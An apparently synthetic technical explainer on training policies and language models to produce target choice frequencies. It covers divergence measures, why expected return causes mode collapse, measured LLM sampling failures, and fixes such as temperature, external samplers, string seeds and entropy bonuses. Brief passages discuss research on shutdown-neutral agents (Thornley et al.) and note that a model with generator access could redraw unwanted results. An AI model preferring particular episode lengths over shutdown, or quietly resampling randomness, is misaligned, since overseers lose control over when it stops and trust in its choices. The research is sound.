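# Training policies to hit target behavior distributions across many episodes

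## Why an ordinary reward does not fix how often a policy makes each choice

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a reward function scores the result, and the training algorithm makes higher-scoring behavior more likely. The goal usually applies to each run, such as reaching an exit or giving a correct answer. Other goals apply to frequencies across many runs. For example, a designer may want a program to pick two options equally often, or to answer "yes" to a survey question in 62 of every 100 runs. One run cannot meet or miss such a goal, and a reward that scores each run separately does not single out the intended frequencies.

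Suppose a delivery robot can reach its customer by a left or right route, and its designer wants it to take each route half the time, say to spread the wear on two bridges. The robot's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, from depot to customer. The *outcome* is the feature of a finished episode whose frequency matters, here the route. The policy's *choice distribution* gives the probability of each outcome over many runs of the same situation. The *target distribution* is the choice distribution that training should produce, here half left and half right.

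Targets of this kind come up in several fields. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) mention simulated survey respondents, where a thousand copies of the most common answer would be useless, and note that language models can often state a distribution correctly yet fail to sample from it. Writers of multiple-choice tests want the correct answer to fall in each position equally often, so that test-takers can't use position to guess it. In rock-paper-scissors, the safe strategy is to play each move a third of the time, since an opponent can exploit any bias; game theorists call this a mixed strategy. In AI safety, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, want agents that are neutral about when they get shut down, and treat random choice between shorter and longer episodes as the behavioral sign of having no preference.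 They train agents to choose this way with DReST, a reward that shrinks when an agent repeats an earlier choice of episode length.

### Measuring the gap between a policy and its target

The usual measures are simplest to define for a coin flip. Suppose the target is a fair coin and the policy produces heads with probability 0.9.

*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. The formula is H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over the outcomes x and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that always lands heads has 0, and the 90/10 coin has about 0.47. Thornley and colleagues apply this formula to episode lengths to measure how neutral their agents are. But entropy does not depend on which outcome has which probability. A robot that goes left 70% of the time and a robot that goes right 70% of the time both have an entropy of 0.88 bits, so entropy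 alone can confirm an even split between two routes but not a 70/30 split.

*KL divergence*, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)), measures how far one distribution is from another. Its value depends on which distribution comes first. It is 0.53 bits with the 90/10 coin first and the fair coin second, and 0.74 bits in the opposite order. If we compare a coin that always lands heads with the fair coin, the divergence is 1 bit with the always-heads coin first. It is infinite with the fair coin first, because the fair coin sometimes lands tails and the other coin never does.

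*Total variation (TV) distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. For the 90/10 coin and the fair coin, it is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. Swapping the two distributions does not change it.

An evaluator often cannot read a policy's probabilities directly and has to estimate them from a finite number of runs, which adds sampling error. In 100 tosses, a fair coin misses 50 heads by about 4 on average, so the expected TV distance between its observed frequencies and the target is about 0.04. A measured TV of 0.04 after 100 tosses is therefore no evidence of a fault. The expected TV is 0.12 for 10 tosses and 0.013 for 1,000. It also rises with the number of outcomes. A perfect sampler choosing uniformly among ten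 options has an expected TV of about 0.12 after 100 draws.

Arabi and colleagues therefore report *excess TV*, which is the measured TV distance minus a perfect sampler's average TV distance over the same number of draws. A coin that lands heads 57 times in 100 has a TV of 0.07 and an excess TV of 0.03. Luck alone can make excess TV negative. For example, a coin that lands heads 52 times in 100 has an excess TV of −0.02.

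### Expected return is linear in the probabilities

Standard training looks for the policy with the highest *expected return*, the average total reward over the episodes that the policy generates. When the reward depends only on the outcome, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a sum over outcomes of probability times reward. If the robot goes left with probability p, its expected return is

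J(p) = p · r(left) + (1 − p) · r(right) = r(right) + p · (r(left) − r(right)).

This is a straight line in p. If one route earns more than the other, the best policy always takes that route. If the two rewards are equal, the line is flat, so every value of p is equally good. No choice of the two rewards therefore makes the even split the single best policy.

Expected return is highest when the policy always takes the better-paid route, however small the difference in reward. Suppose the left route earns 1.00 and the right route, which takes a few seconds longer, earns 0.99. An even split has an expected return of 0.995, and always going left has 1.00. If the gap shrinks to 0.001, expected return rises more slowly with p, the probability of going left, and training may take longer, but the maximum is still at p = 1.

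However many outcomes there are, a policy can't get more reward on average by mixing them than by always choosing the best one, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it. The same is true of longer tasks with many decisions. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) cites the textbook result that in any Markov decision process, the standard formal model of such tasks, at least one of the best policies is deterministic. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same situation.

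A designer might respond by making the two rewards exactly equal. The even split is then optimal, but so is every other mixture, including always left. Sinha and colleagues' equation for idealized training shows what follows. For two outcomes i and j, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities changes at the rate

p(i) · a(i) − p(j) · a(j),

where a, the *advantage*, is an outcome's reward minus the policy's current average reward. With two equal routes both advantages are zero and so is the rate. A policy that starts at 80% left stays at 80% left. If noise in training moves it to 90%, no term in the objective moves it back.

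Sinha and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a policy will collapse onto one outcome even when rewards are equal. Their own equation gives no drift for the robot with two equal routes, but it does give drift when a worse option is also available. If a muddy footpath earns 0, both roads earn 1, and the policy starts at 50% left, 30% right and 20% footpath, then the average reward is 0.8 and each road has an advantage of 0.2. The left road's term is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the right road's is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the left road becomes more likely relative to the right, although the two are equally good. The drift weakens as the footpath becomes rare, but it never reverses. This is one way a policy can reach *mode collapse*, where it concentrates on one or a few outcomes although others are equally acceptable.

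### Formal results on what a reward can express

The robot's case is small enough to check by hand. Theorists have studied more generally which tasks a reward can express. Most of their work concerns *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the latest step (the current state, the action and perhaps the next state) and not on earlier steps.

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. One such reward gives 1 for the prescribed action in each state and 0 for any other. This approach fails for a policy that should randomize, because any reward that makes an even split between two choices optimal also makes each choice optimal on its own.

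Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem with deterministic policies in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A reward that makes every acceptable policy optimal can make unacceptable ones optimal too. In one of their examples, an agent has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. If both are optimal, each action must be a best choice in each state, so the two policies that repeat one action everywhere are also optimal. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid has no matching reward for a related reason. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 at a time, and in nearly every setting some sets had no matching reward. Their theorems cover only deterministic policies, so they do not directly settle anything about frequencies. But a similar difficulty applies, because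 the reward values choices one by one while the task depends on how the choices relate to each other.

A second theorem of Skalse and Abate is closer to the robot's case. They consider an agent with several reward functions and a rule for trading them off, and prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. If one reward function gives the robot 1 for a left trip and another gives it 1 for a right trip, the expected returns are p and 1 − p. The rule "make the smaller return as large as possible" selects exactly p = ½, which is what the designer wants. This rule, which Skalse and Abate call MaxMin, is not a weighted sum, and they show that no single Markov reward ranks policies the same way.

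A reward that can depend on the whole episode has the same limitation as a Markov reward. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives, including an arbitrary function that assigns a number to each complete trajectory (the full sequence of states and actions in an episode). One of its proofs uses an environment with a single choice between two paths, which has the same structure as the robot's problem. The objective is to take path A at least half the time, with no preference beyond that. Suppose some function f of trajectories expressed this objective. Always taking A must beat always taking B, so f(A) > f(B). But always taking A must tie with an even mixture, so f(A) = ½f(A) + ½f(B), which contradicts the first requirement because it forces f(A) = f(B). A companion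 proof shows that when the objective includes entropy, a mixture can rank differently from two equally good pure choices, whereas any function that scores single trajectories must rank all three equally.

Subramani and colleagues also raise the best objection to wanting such targets, which is that the designer may be unreasonable to want them. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences over lotteries amount to maximizing an expected utility exactly when they satisfy a few axioms. One of these, independence, implies that someone indifferent between left and right must be equally content with a coin flip between them. A designer who strictly prefers the flip violates this axiom.

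The trouble comes from scoring each trip separately rather than scoring all the trips together. The objection seems right for a single trip, since the flip ends in left or right and either is fine. But the designer with two bridges cares about the wear after a thousand trips. If all thousand trips count as one outcome, preferring 500 left and 500 right to 1,000 left is an ordinary preference that breaks no axiom. The survey researcher is in the same position, since the product is the sample and no single respondent matters much.

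### Variation within an episode and across episodes

A policy that varies its behavior within each run is easy to confuse with one that varies from run to run. Mutti and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough steps to explore both. If the agent cannot remember where it has been, the best it can do is choose a room at random each time it is in the middle. Over many episodes it splits its time evenly between the rooms, but in any one episode it has an even chance of exploring the same room twice. An agent with memory does better by always going left and then right, with no randomness.

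Entropy can measure either kind of variation, depending on whether one averages over episodes before or after computing it. For the forgetful agent, the entropy of the average division of time between rooms is 1 bit, but the average entropy of a single episode is half a bit, because half the episodes have an entropy of 1 bit and half have 0. For the agent with memory, both are 1 bit. Mutti and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy with memory can always maximize the average per-episode entropy, whereas policies without memory generally fall short of the maximum.

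Suppose the outcome is the room the agent enters first. The agent with memory always enters the left room first, so its choice distribution has zero entropy, even if each episode is balanced between the rooms. An agent that instead picks one room by a coin flip and explores it twice has no variety within an episode but has a 50/50 distribution across episodes. An evaluator who logs only the total time spent in each room across all episodes cannot tell these two agents apart.

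"Half the time" is also ambiguous between the probability on each run and the count over a batch. This is easy to miss with ordinary rewards because, as *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, when the objective is a plain sum of rewards, the same policy is best whether it will run for a few episodes or infinitely many. When the objective is nonlinear in the distribution, a policy that is best in the long run can do markedly worse over a few episodes. A robot that flips a fair coin before each trip splits only about a quarter of ten-trip batches exactly five–five, while a robot that keeps a logbook and alternates splits all of them that way. Alternating is better for bridge wear but disastrous if someone is waiting to ambush the robot, since after one trip the next is certain. A target distribution, as defined above, concerns the probability on each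 run, so the alternating robot does not meet it. There is a slight sign of this in its counts, since after 100 trips its TV distance is 0 and its excess TV is therefore −0.04, better than a random robot would average.

### Three ways to specify a frequency

One solution is to add a term to the objective that is not linear in the probabilities. Suppose both routes earn 1 and the designer adds the entropy of the choice distribution, in bits. The objective becomes 1 + H(p), which equals 1 when the robot always takes the same route and 2 at the even split, so it is no longer flat and peaks at the split the designer wants. For uneven targets, the designer can instead penalize the KL divergence from a *reference policy*, a fixed policy that training keeps the learned policy close to. Skalse and Abate suggest that an algorithm could also directly increase a trade-off between several expected returns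 by following its slope, provided the trade-off is differentiable, meaning it has a slope everywhere.

Another option is to let the reward for one episode depend on other episodes, either earlier ones or ones sampled alongside it. A left trip then earns less when left trips have been too common. This reward scores the collection of trips, which is what the preference is about. But an agent that can see its earlier trips, like the robot with the logbook, can alternate. Thornley and colleagues prevent this by making the runs in a series indistinguishable to the agent, so it can vary its choices only by randomizing.

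The remaining way is to drop the reward and use supervised learning, training the model to imitate either the target distribution itself or a set of examples in the right proportions. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to each example. For the even split, if the model gives one route probability p, the average loss is −½ log₂ p − ½ log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit at p = ½, rises on both sides, and becomes infinite if the model gives either route zero probability. The logarithm gives the loss the curvature that expected return lacks, but the trainer has to know the target probabilities, or have data that already follow them, before training.

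## Stating the target and deciding whether training is needed

A designer who wants a policy to produce behaviors at certain frequencies has to state the exact target before choosing a training method. The designer should then measure how far the untrained policy is from that target and check whether a simpler fix would be enough. Most measurements so far are of language models, where a few lines of ordinary code sometimes match the target better than training does.

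### Decisions about the target

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, so someone has to decide which texts count as the same outcome. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) asked models to complete sentences about drawing a colored marble from a bag, and added up the probabilities of "red" and "Red", with and without a space in front. Arabi and colleagues accept almost nothing beyond the bare outcome, so they treat "The outcome is 3" as invalid. Actions that take several tokens are harder to score. As Gu, De and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the probability of the first token doesn't give the probability of either action.

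Invalid replies also need a rule. Suppose a model asked to flip a fair coin 100 times answers heads 40 times, tails 40 times and something else 20 times. The TV distance from the target is 0 if the evaluator discards the other 20 replies, and 0.2 if it counts them as a third outcome with target probability zero. Arabi and colleagues use the second rule in training. In evaluation, they discard invalid replies and report their rate separately.

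Counts may not distinguish outcomes that should never happen from outcomes that should happen rarely. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.005 has an 8% chance of showing no heads in 500 flips. Zeros in the target are also a reason to prefer TV over KL divergence, because KL(policy || target) is infinite if the policy ever produces a forbidden outcome.

The designer must also decide whether the target holds for every prompt or only on average over prompts. A model that always picks the first option listed is deterministic on every prompt, but it will choose each of two options half the time if a program shuffles their order. That may be good enough for a multiple-choice test, where each question appears once and test-takers can't predict the shuffle, but not for a security agent that gets the same request every night. Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025),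 a follow-up to the marble study, acknowledges that a model with lopsided answers could still balance out over many variations of a prompt. However, the models it covers had stable preferences for particular colors and positions, so a designer can't count on this. Pooled data can hide such preferences, as the section on auditing discusses.

Finally, the prompt may state the probabilities, as in "Heads with probability 0.005", or only imply them. A reader can work them out for a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles, but "Tell me a random city", an example from *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026), doesn't settle whether Tokyo should come up more often than a small town. Missing a stated target is usually a failure to sample, but if the target is only implied, the model may have inferred the wrong distribution, so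 the evaluator should also ask it what the target distribution is.

### How far untrained models miss

Arabi and colleagues told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, that a biased coin comes up Heads only 0.5% of the time, and asked for one flip. The model put probability 0.678 on Heads. In five of the six distribution families they tested, the model named the family and its parameters correctly for at least 90% of targets, but its median excess TV in those families ranged from 0.37 to 0.82. For 27 targets with few outcomes, they computed the model's probabilities exactly and found a median TV of 0.37 before any sampling, so sampling noise does not explain the mismatch. Larger untrained models did no better.

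GPT-4o fails differently, in that it tends to repeat a single answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, called it 200 times for each of several targets. Asked for A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B all 200 times, so the instruction affected which answer it gave but not how often it gave it. For a target of half 1s and half 5s, with no 2s, 3s or 4s, it answered 1 every time, which obeyed the exclusions but not the even split. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52%.

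TV can be low despite this kind of collapse. A model that always answered Tails for the 0.005 coin would have a TV of 0.005, compared with about 0.67 for Qwen, even though it would never answer Heads. If the rare outcome matters, the designer has to check it separately.

In some tasks, only the probability of the least likely outcome matters. Gu and colleagues asked three Gemini models, 1,024 times each, to pick one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability. An attacker watches for a while and then attacks the server that the agent inspects least. Against a uniform agent, the attack succeeds 75% of the time, the lowest rate any inspection policy can achieve. Against the Gemini models, it succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time, because each model almost never inspected one of the servers. The order in which options were listed also affected what models chose. When asked for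 a uniform choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", models favored "up", but when the list began with "up, down", they favored "left" and "right".

Models do no better when the context implies the probabilities. Lovering and colleagues found that GPT-4o put 99.7% of its probability on red for the bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles. They tested 12 models on 165,000 marble problems and scored them with a distance, where lower is better, that is about 1.4 times TV for two options. GPT-4o scored 0.40, slightly better than a rule that always picks the more numerous color (0.47). A rule that always puts 70% on the more numerous color scored 0.15 and beat every model.

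Newer models have not clearly fixed this. Kensho ran 10,000 new marble problems on each of several later models. GPT-5.2, with reasoning off, always picked the more numerous color, and GPT-4.1-mini almost always picked the first one listed. Jang and colleagues repeated their tests on five other models and found a TV above 0.20 in 21 of 25 combinations of model and target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time they asked for a number from 1 to 100. GPT-5.4 varied more, giving its most common number in only 11% of calls and its most common answer to the 70/30 target in 77%. Since models differ this much, designers should measure the one they plan to use. A few hundred calls per prompt will reveal failures this large, because a perfect sampler's expected TV for a fair coin is only 0.03 after 200 calls.

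Much of the damage comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor, or *base model*, into an assistant. Jang and colleagues tested an open model, OLMo-2, at its published training stages. Mean TV rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after supervised training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Because the rise began before reinforcement learning, the linearity of expected return, described in the previous section, can't be the whole explanation. The early rise may occur because supervised training also sharpens a model when its examples show one good answer per question. Base models are also unreliable samplers. All three that Jang and colleagues compared with their instruction-tuned versions failed on both uneven five-option targets.

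### Temperature

*Temperature*, written T, is the most familiar control over a language model's randomness. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. At T = 1 they stay the same, and at T = 2 they become 0.55 and 0.45. At T = 0 the more likely token has probability 1, so the policy is deterministic no matter how well its original probabilities matched the target.

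Changing the temperature never changes which option is more likely. Qwen gives Heads a probability of 0.678, and this stays above one half at every temperature, so the closest it can get to a target of 0.005 is an even split, which is still off by 0.495. GPT-4o favors the correct option on the 70/30 target, but much too strongly. Jang and colleagues found that it made A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. Bringing that ratio down to 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's API allows at most 2. Different targets also need different temperatures, and one five-option target would need about 56 or more.

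High temperatures also damage the rest of the reply, because the setting applies to every token. Gu and colleagues tested Qwen models at temperatures up to T = 10. The samples still failed statistical tests, and the models often failed to put their answers in the required format. Varying top-k and top-p, which discard unlikely tokens before each draw, didn't help either.

Arabi and colleagues used knowledge of each target to choose the best temperature for it. On 100 targets from unfamiliar families, this removed only 19% of the excess TV, lowering the median from 0.589 to 0.478. Temperature is enough when there are two single-token options, the model already favors the option that should be more common, and the designer can measure the model's probabilities on a fixed prompt. One value of T then gives the desired ratio, if the interface allows that value.

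### Drawing the outcome outside the model

An ordinary program can make the choice instead. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces whose lengths are the target probabilities, draws a random number from that interval, and picks the outcome whose piece contains that number. For the 0.005 coin, any number below 0.005 means heads. The program then passes the outcome to the model to carry out. The frequencies are exact for practical purposes. If the program logs its seed (the number that starts the random number generator) and every draw, an outsider can replay each choice.

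The program should make the random draw instead of the model. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run their own sampling code, the models kept getting the same answers, probably because the computing environment reset the generator to a fixed seed on each call. Telling the models to seed the generator with the current time helped, but Gemini 2.5 did not always comply, and calls made at nearly the same moment could still produce biased results. Gu and colleagues suggest using a sampler that keeps its state between calls. A model with free access to a generator could also reject its first result and draw again.

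A milder version is to put a random number in the prompt and have the model convert it into a choice. Given 0.639 and a list of seven colors, one model in the study multiplied by 7, rounded down to 4, counted from zero and answered "purple", the fifth color. With this method, Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more passed a statistical test for uniform digits, while those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion failed. For a bell curve, which takes harder arithmetic, only models with 8 billion or more passed. The randomness still comes from outside the model, so an auditor can check each conversion against a log of the numbers.

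### Asking the model to make its own randomness

Telling a model to be more random does little. Jang and colleagues tried seven ways to improve the plain request, including naming the bias, showing 20 examples in the right proportions, and telling the model about its past failures. Mean TV on their five targets stayed between 0.43 and 0.52.

One of the seven told GPT-4o to follow the procedure above, inventing a number between 0 and 1 and looking up its outcome. On the 70/30 target, every number it invented was between 0.23 and 0.65. Every number up to 0.7 means A, so it answered A every time. The error came from the invented numbers, since GPT-4o looked up every outcome correctly.

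*String Seed of Thought*, a prompting method from Misaki and Akiba (2025), gets around this by asking the model for a long random string and then a calculation on it. A common calculation is to add up the characters' numeric codes and take the remainder after dividing by the number of options. Combining many slightly random characters can produce a nearly fair choice. Suppose the model answers heads when the sum is even, and each character independently has a 70% chance of having an even code. The chance of heads is then 70% with one character, 50.5% with five, and 50.005% with ten. Misaki and Akiba prove a general bound for independent characters, and another for correlated characters that uses a randomly chosen hash function instead of the sum.

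They tested five models on five targets, with ten runs of 100 calls each, and scored them by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that is always finite. With the method, GPT-4o's divergence on a 30/70 coin fell from 0.117, the score for always giving the 70% answer, to 0.010. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 0.070 to 0.0015, about as good as a true generator's 0.0019. The method improved 24 of the 25 combinations of model and target, and the exception was a fair coin on which the model was already close to perfect. In further tests with DeepSeek-R1, the method also beat raising the temperature. Rewording the prompt and shuffling the options worked well for even targets but less well for uneven ones, probably because shuffling cancels a preference for certain positions without introducing the 70/30 ratio.

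Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the method's calculation wrong. A larger model failed when it used only the first digit of its strings, which kept coming out the same. The extra text also makes every choice slower and more expensive. An auditor can recompute the answer from the string, but can't confirm that the string was random.

### Asking the model to write out the distribution

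In *verbalized sampling*, the model lists several possible answers with a probability for each, and a program draws one of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities. The model only has to describe the distribution, which it may do well.

This works for simple targets. When GPT-4o wrote out the probabilities and a program drew 200 samples, Jang and colleagues measured a mean TV of 0.03, no higher than a perfect sampler would get. Asking for a list of 20 samples in one call matched the overall proportions equally well. But GPT-4o wrote the items in nearly the same order every time, so taking only the first item of each list would bring back the collapse.

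Implied targets are harder. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from US opinion polls and compared GPT-4o's answers with the real ones. When it answered as 100 simulated people, the TV from the real results was 0.46. When it estimated the whole distribution in one call, the TV was 0.22. The remaining error is in its estimate of public opinion, so sampling from that estimate more carefully won't reduce it. For researchers who need an answer from each simulated person, Jang and colleagues vary the order of the options and the wording of the question from call to call, which lowers the TV from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost.

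Arabi and colleagues got much worse results from their small Qwen model, whose excess TV fell only from 0.589 to 0.518. The probabilities it wrote out were wrong, with a median TV of 0.71 from the target. Part of the difference between the models is that GPT-4o mostly had to copy probabilities from the prompt, whereas Qwen often had to compute them from a formula. A model can fail at this computation even when it names the distribution correctly.

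With open-ended requests, a program can draw only from the answers on the list, and a list of five jokes leaves out nearly all possible jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities did about as well as, or slightly worse than, asking for all the answers. The comparison counted how many valid answers the lists covered but did not test the answers' frequencies.

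### When to train

If a program can list the outcomes and their probabilities when the choice comes up, a logged external random generator is the best option, and training would not improve accuracy. This covers coin flips with stated probabilities, mixed strategies in simple games, and the position of the correct answer in a test question. If only the model can turn a random draw into an answer, as when it writes a story from a random starting point, a random number in the prompt or a string seed may be enough, provided the model is capable and the extra text is acceptable.

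An external generator does not help when nobody can list the valid outcomes or when the distribution is only implied, as Baldelli and colleagues note about requests like the one for a random city. The model can first write down its best guess at the distribution, but the frequencies will be only as accurate as that guess. Training is an alternative, and the later sections on group rewards and supervised calibration cover two methods, the witness advantage and fine-tuning on stated distributions.

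Training is also necessary when the target concerns the policy's own probabilities, as with the shutdown-neutral agents of Thornley and colleagues. A program could flip a coin and instruct such an agent to take the long or the short episode. The frequencies would match the target, but the agent's own probabilities would be unchanged, and it would return to its old choice once the instructions stopped.

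## Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds α times the policy's entropy to the expected reward, where α is a positive number that the trainer chooses. Reinforcement learning researchers mostly use it to keep an agent exploring. It also changes which choice distribution is optimal, and for a single decision, an exact formula gives that distribution.

### The optimal distribution

The formula is simplest if entropy uses natural logarithms, which give it in nats instead of bits (1 bit is 0.693 nats). If the delivery robot goes left with probability p, the objective is

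J(p) = p · r(left) + (1 − p) · r(right) + α · H(p).

Its slope is r(left) − r(right) − α ln(p/(1 − p)). Setting this to zero gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (r(left) − r(right))/α.

With any number of outcomes, the optimum is p\*(x) = exp(r(x)/α)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This follows from an identity used in *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). The objective equals α ln Z − α D(p‖p\*), where D is the KL divergence in nats. Z does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when p equals p\*, so no other distribution does as well.

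With the earlier rewards of 1.00 for the left route and 0.99 for the right, and with α = 0.1, the best policy goes left 52.5% of the time instead of always.

For an uneven target, the designer has to set a specific gap between the rewards. A 70/30 split needs a gap of α ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847α, which is 0.0847 when α = 0.1. If the true gap is 0.05 larger than intended, the odds of going left become exp(1.347), and the robot goes left 79% of the time. If the gap is 0.05 too small, it goes left 59% of the time. Errors of this size are easy to make when the reward comes from a learned model or includes small costs for time and fuel.

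A larger α makes the split less sensitive to such errors: at α = 1, the same error of 0.05 moves 70% only to 71%. But it also gives bad options more probability. If both roads earn 1 and the muddy footpath earns 0, the optimal robot takes the footpath 0.002% of the time at α = 0.1 and 16% of the time at α = 1. The designer can offset this by penalizing the footpath heavily, but only if they know in advance which options are bad.

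This is a serious problem for language models, because most possible texts are wrong answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) states a theorem that for any small enough α, the optimal policy is exactly uniform over correct answers and never gives a wrong one. The formula above contradicts this except in the limit as α goes to zero. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, each wrong answer has exp(−1/α) times the probability of a correct one. At α = 0.1, a wrong answer is 22,000 times less likely than a correct one, but if there are a million wrong answers for every correct one, the optimal policy is still wrong 98% of the time. The paper also warns that the bonus can shift probability to wrong answers, and proposes a different method partly for that reason.

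Some algorithms also rescale the rewards, which undoes a carefully chosen gap between them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models to reason, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. With only two possible rewards, the division cancels the size of the gap, so gaps of 0.0847 and 0.5 produce nearly the same training signal. A designer who wants a 70/30 split has to turn off the division.

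### Entropy over actions and entropy over outcomes

The formula applies directly when a single action determines the outcome. Most tasks take many actions, and the usual bonus sums the entropy of the policy's action probabilities at each step. In a deterministic environment, where the actions determine what happens, the expected sum equals the entropy of the distribution over complete paths. The optimal policy therefore gives each path a probability proportional to exp(return/α), and an outcome's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that lead to it.

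Suppose one short path leads over the left bridge and twenty long ones lead over the right bridge, and all 21 have the same return. The optimal robot takes each path equally often, so it crosses the right bridge 20/21 of the time, or about 95%. After turning right, it still has twenty paths to choose from, which adds α ln 20, or about 3α, in future entropy bonus. At α = 0.1, this has the same effect as adding 0.30 to the reward for every trip over the right bridge.

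*GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) describes how an entropy bonus generally multiplies an end state's probability by the number of paths to it. Longer sequences typically have exponentially more paths, so the bonus can make them far more likely. For the shutdown-neutral agents of Thornley and colleagues, the outcome is the length of the episode, so a bonus on action entropy would tend to push them toward longer episodes.

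*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) notes that the problem disappears if each outcome has exactly one path. Otherwise, the designer can correct the rewards. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) assigns each path a share of its outcome, with the shares for one outcome summing to 1. Adding α times the logarithm of that share to the path's reward cancels the effect of having several paths. With twenty equal shares and α = 0.1, the reward for each right-bridge path falls by 0.30, and the robot returns to an even split. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) instead learn to reach each end state with probability proportional to its reward, however many paths lead there.

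A policy can favor one outcome even more than path counting predicts. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded outcomes, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Path counting predicts that 35/42, or 83%, of samples will reach the first outcome. GRPO with an entropy bonus put nearly 100% of its samples there, although the agent had found both outcomes early in training. The bonus was too weak to prevent this imbalance, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to the larger total training signal that the more common outcome receives. The same feedback favored the left road in the earlier footpath example.

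Some training programs reward the entropy at each step but don't credit earlier actions for the later choices they open up. With these programs, the resulting frequencies depend on how the designer divided the task into steps. If the robot first chooses a bridge and later a street, it crosses the bridges equally often. If it chooses among all 21 paths at the first junction, it again crosses the right bridge 95% of the time.

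### A bonus on the outcomes themselves

To encourage variety over bridges rather than paths, a designer can instead add α times the entropy of the bridge distribution. At the optimum, each bridge's probability is then proportional to exp(r/α), regardless of how many paths cross it. In training, this amounts to adding −α ln p(o) to the reward for outcome o, where p(o) is its current probability. If the robot crosses the right bridge 95% of the time, a right trip gets a bonus of 0.05α and a left trip gets 3α. This difference pushes the policy back toward an even split.

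This bonus requires the probability of each outcome, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead to it. A program can compute that sum for a small grid but not for a language model. *PrAg-PO* (2026) notes that for these models, even the entropy over complete token sequences is intractable. The trainer therefore has to run the same situation many times, sort the results into outcomes and count them. To measure outcome entropy, *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 responses to each question and grouped those with the same final answer.

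Training groups are often much smaller, and small groups give poor estimates. With eight samples from a fair coin, the entropy of the observed frequencies averages 0.90 bits, below the true value of 1 bit. An outcome with a 5% chance is missing from about two-thirds of groups of eight, so the trainer would often have no sample of it to reward. The section on group rewards covers methods that work with counts from groups this small.

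### Automatic tuning of α

The right α depends on the reward scale and the stage of training. Later versions of Soft Actor-Critic, a 2018 algorithm for robot control and similar tasks, therefore adjust α automatically. The designer chooses a target entropy, and the algorithm raises α when the policy's average action entropy is below the target and lowers it when above. Researchers have since built similar controls for language models. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) describes one from 2025, EntroPIC, which uses a proportional-integral controller, a feedback rule that responds to the current error and the errors accumulated so far.

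With two options, automatic tuning can produce a target split regardless of the exact size of the reward gap. A 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.611 nats. If the left route earns more by any amount and tuning holds the entropy at that value, α settles at the gap divided by 0.847, and the robot goes left 70% of the time. But if a small error makes the right route earn more, the split is reversed. If the rewards are equal, every split between 30/70 and 70/30 earns the same reward and meets the entropy target.

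With more options, very different distributions can have the same entropy. Over three routes, a policy has an entropy of about 1 bit if it splits evenly between two routes and never uses the third, or if it takes one route 77% of the time and divides the rest equally between the other two. The rewards determine which of these distributions the policy approaches, so the designer again has to set several reward gaps correctly.

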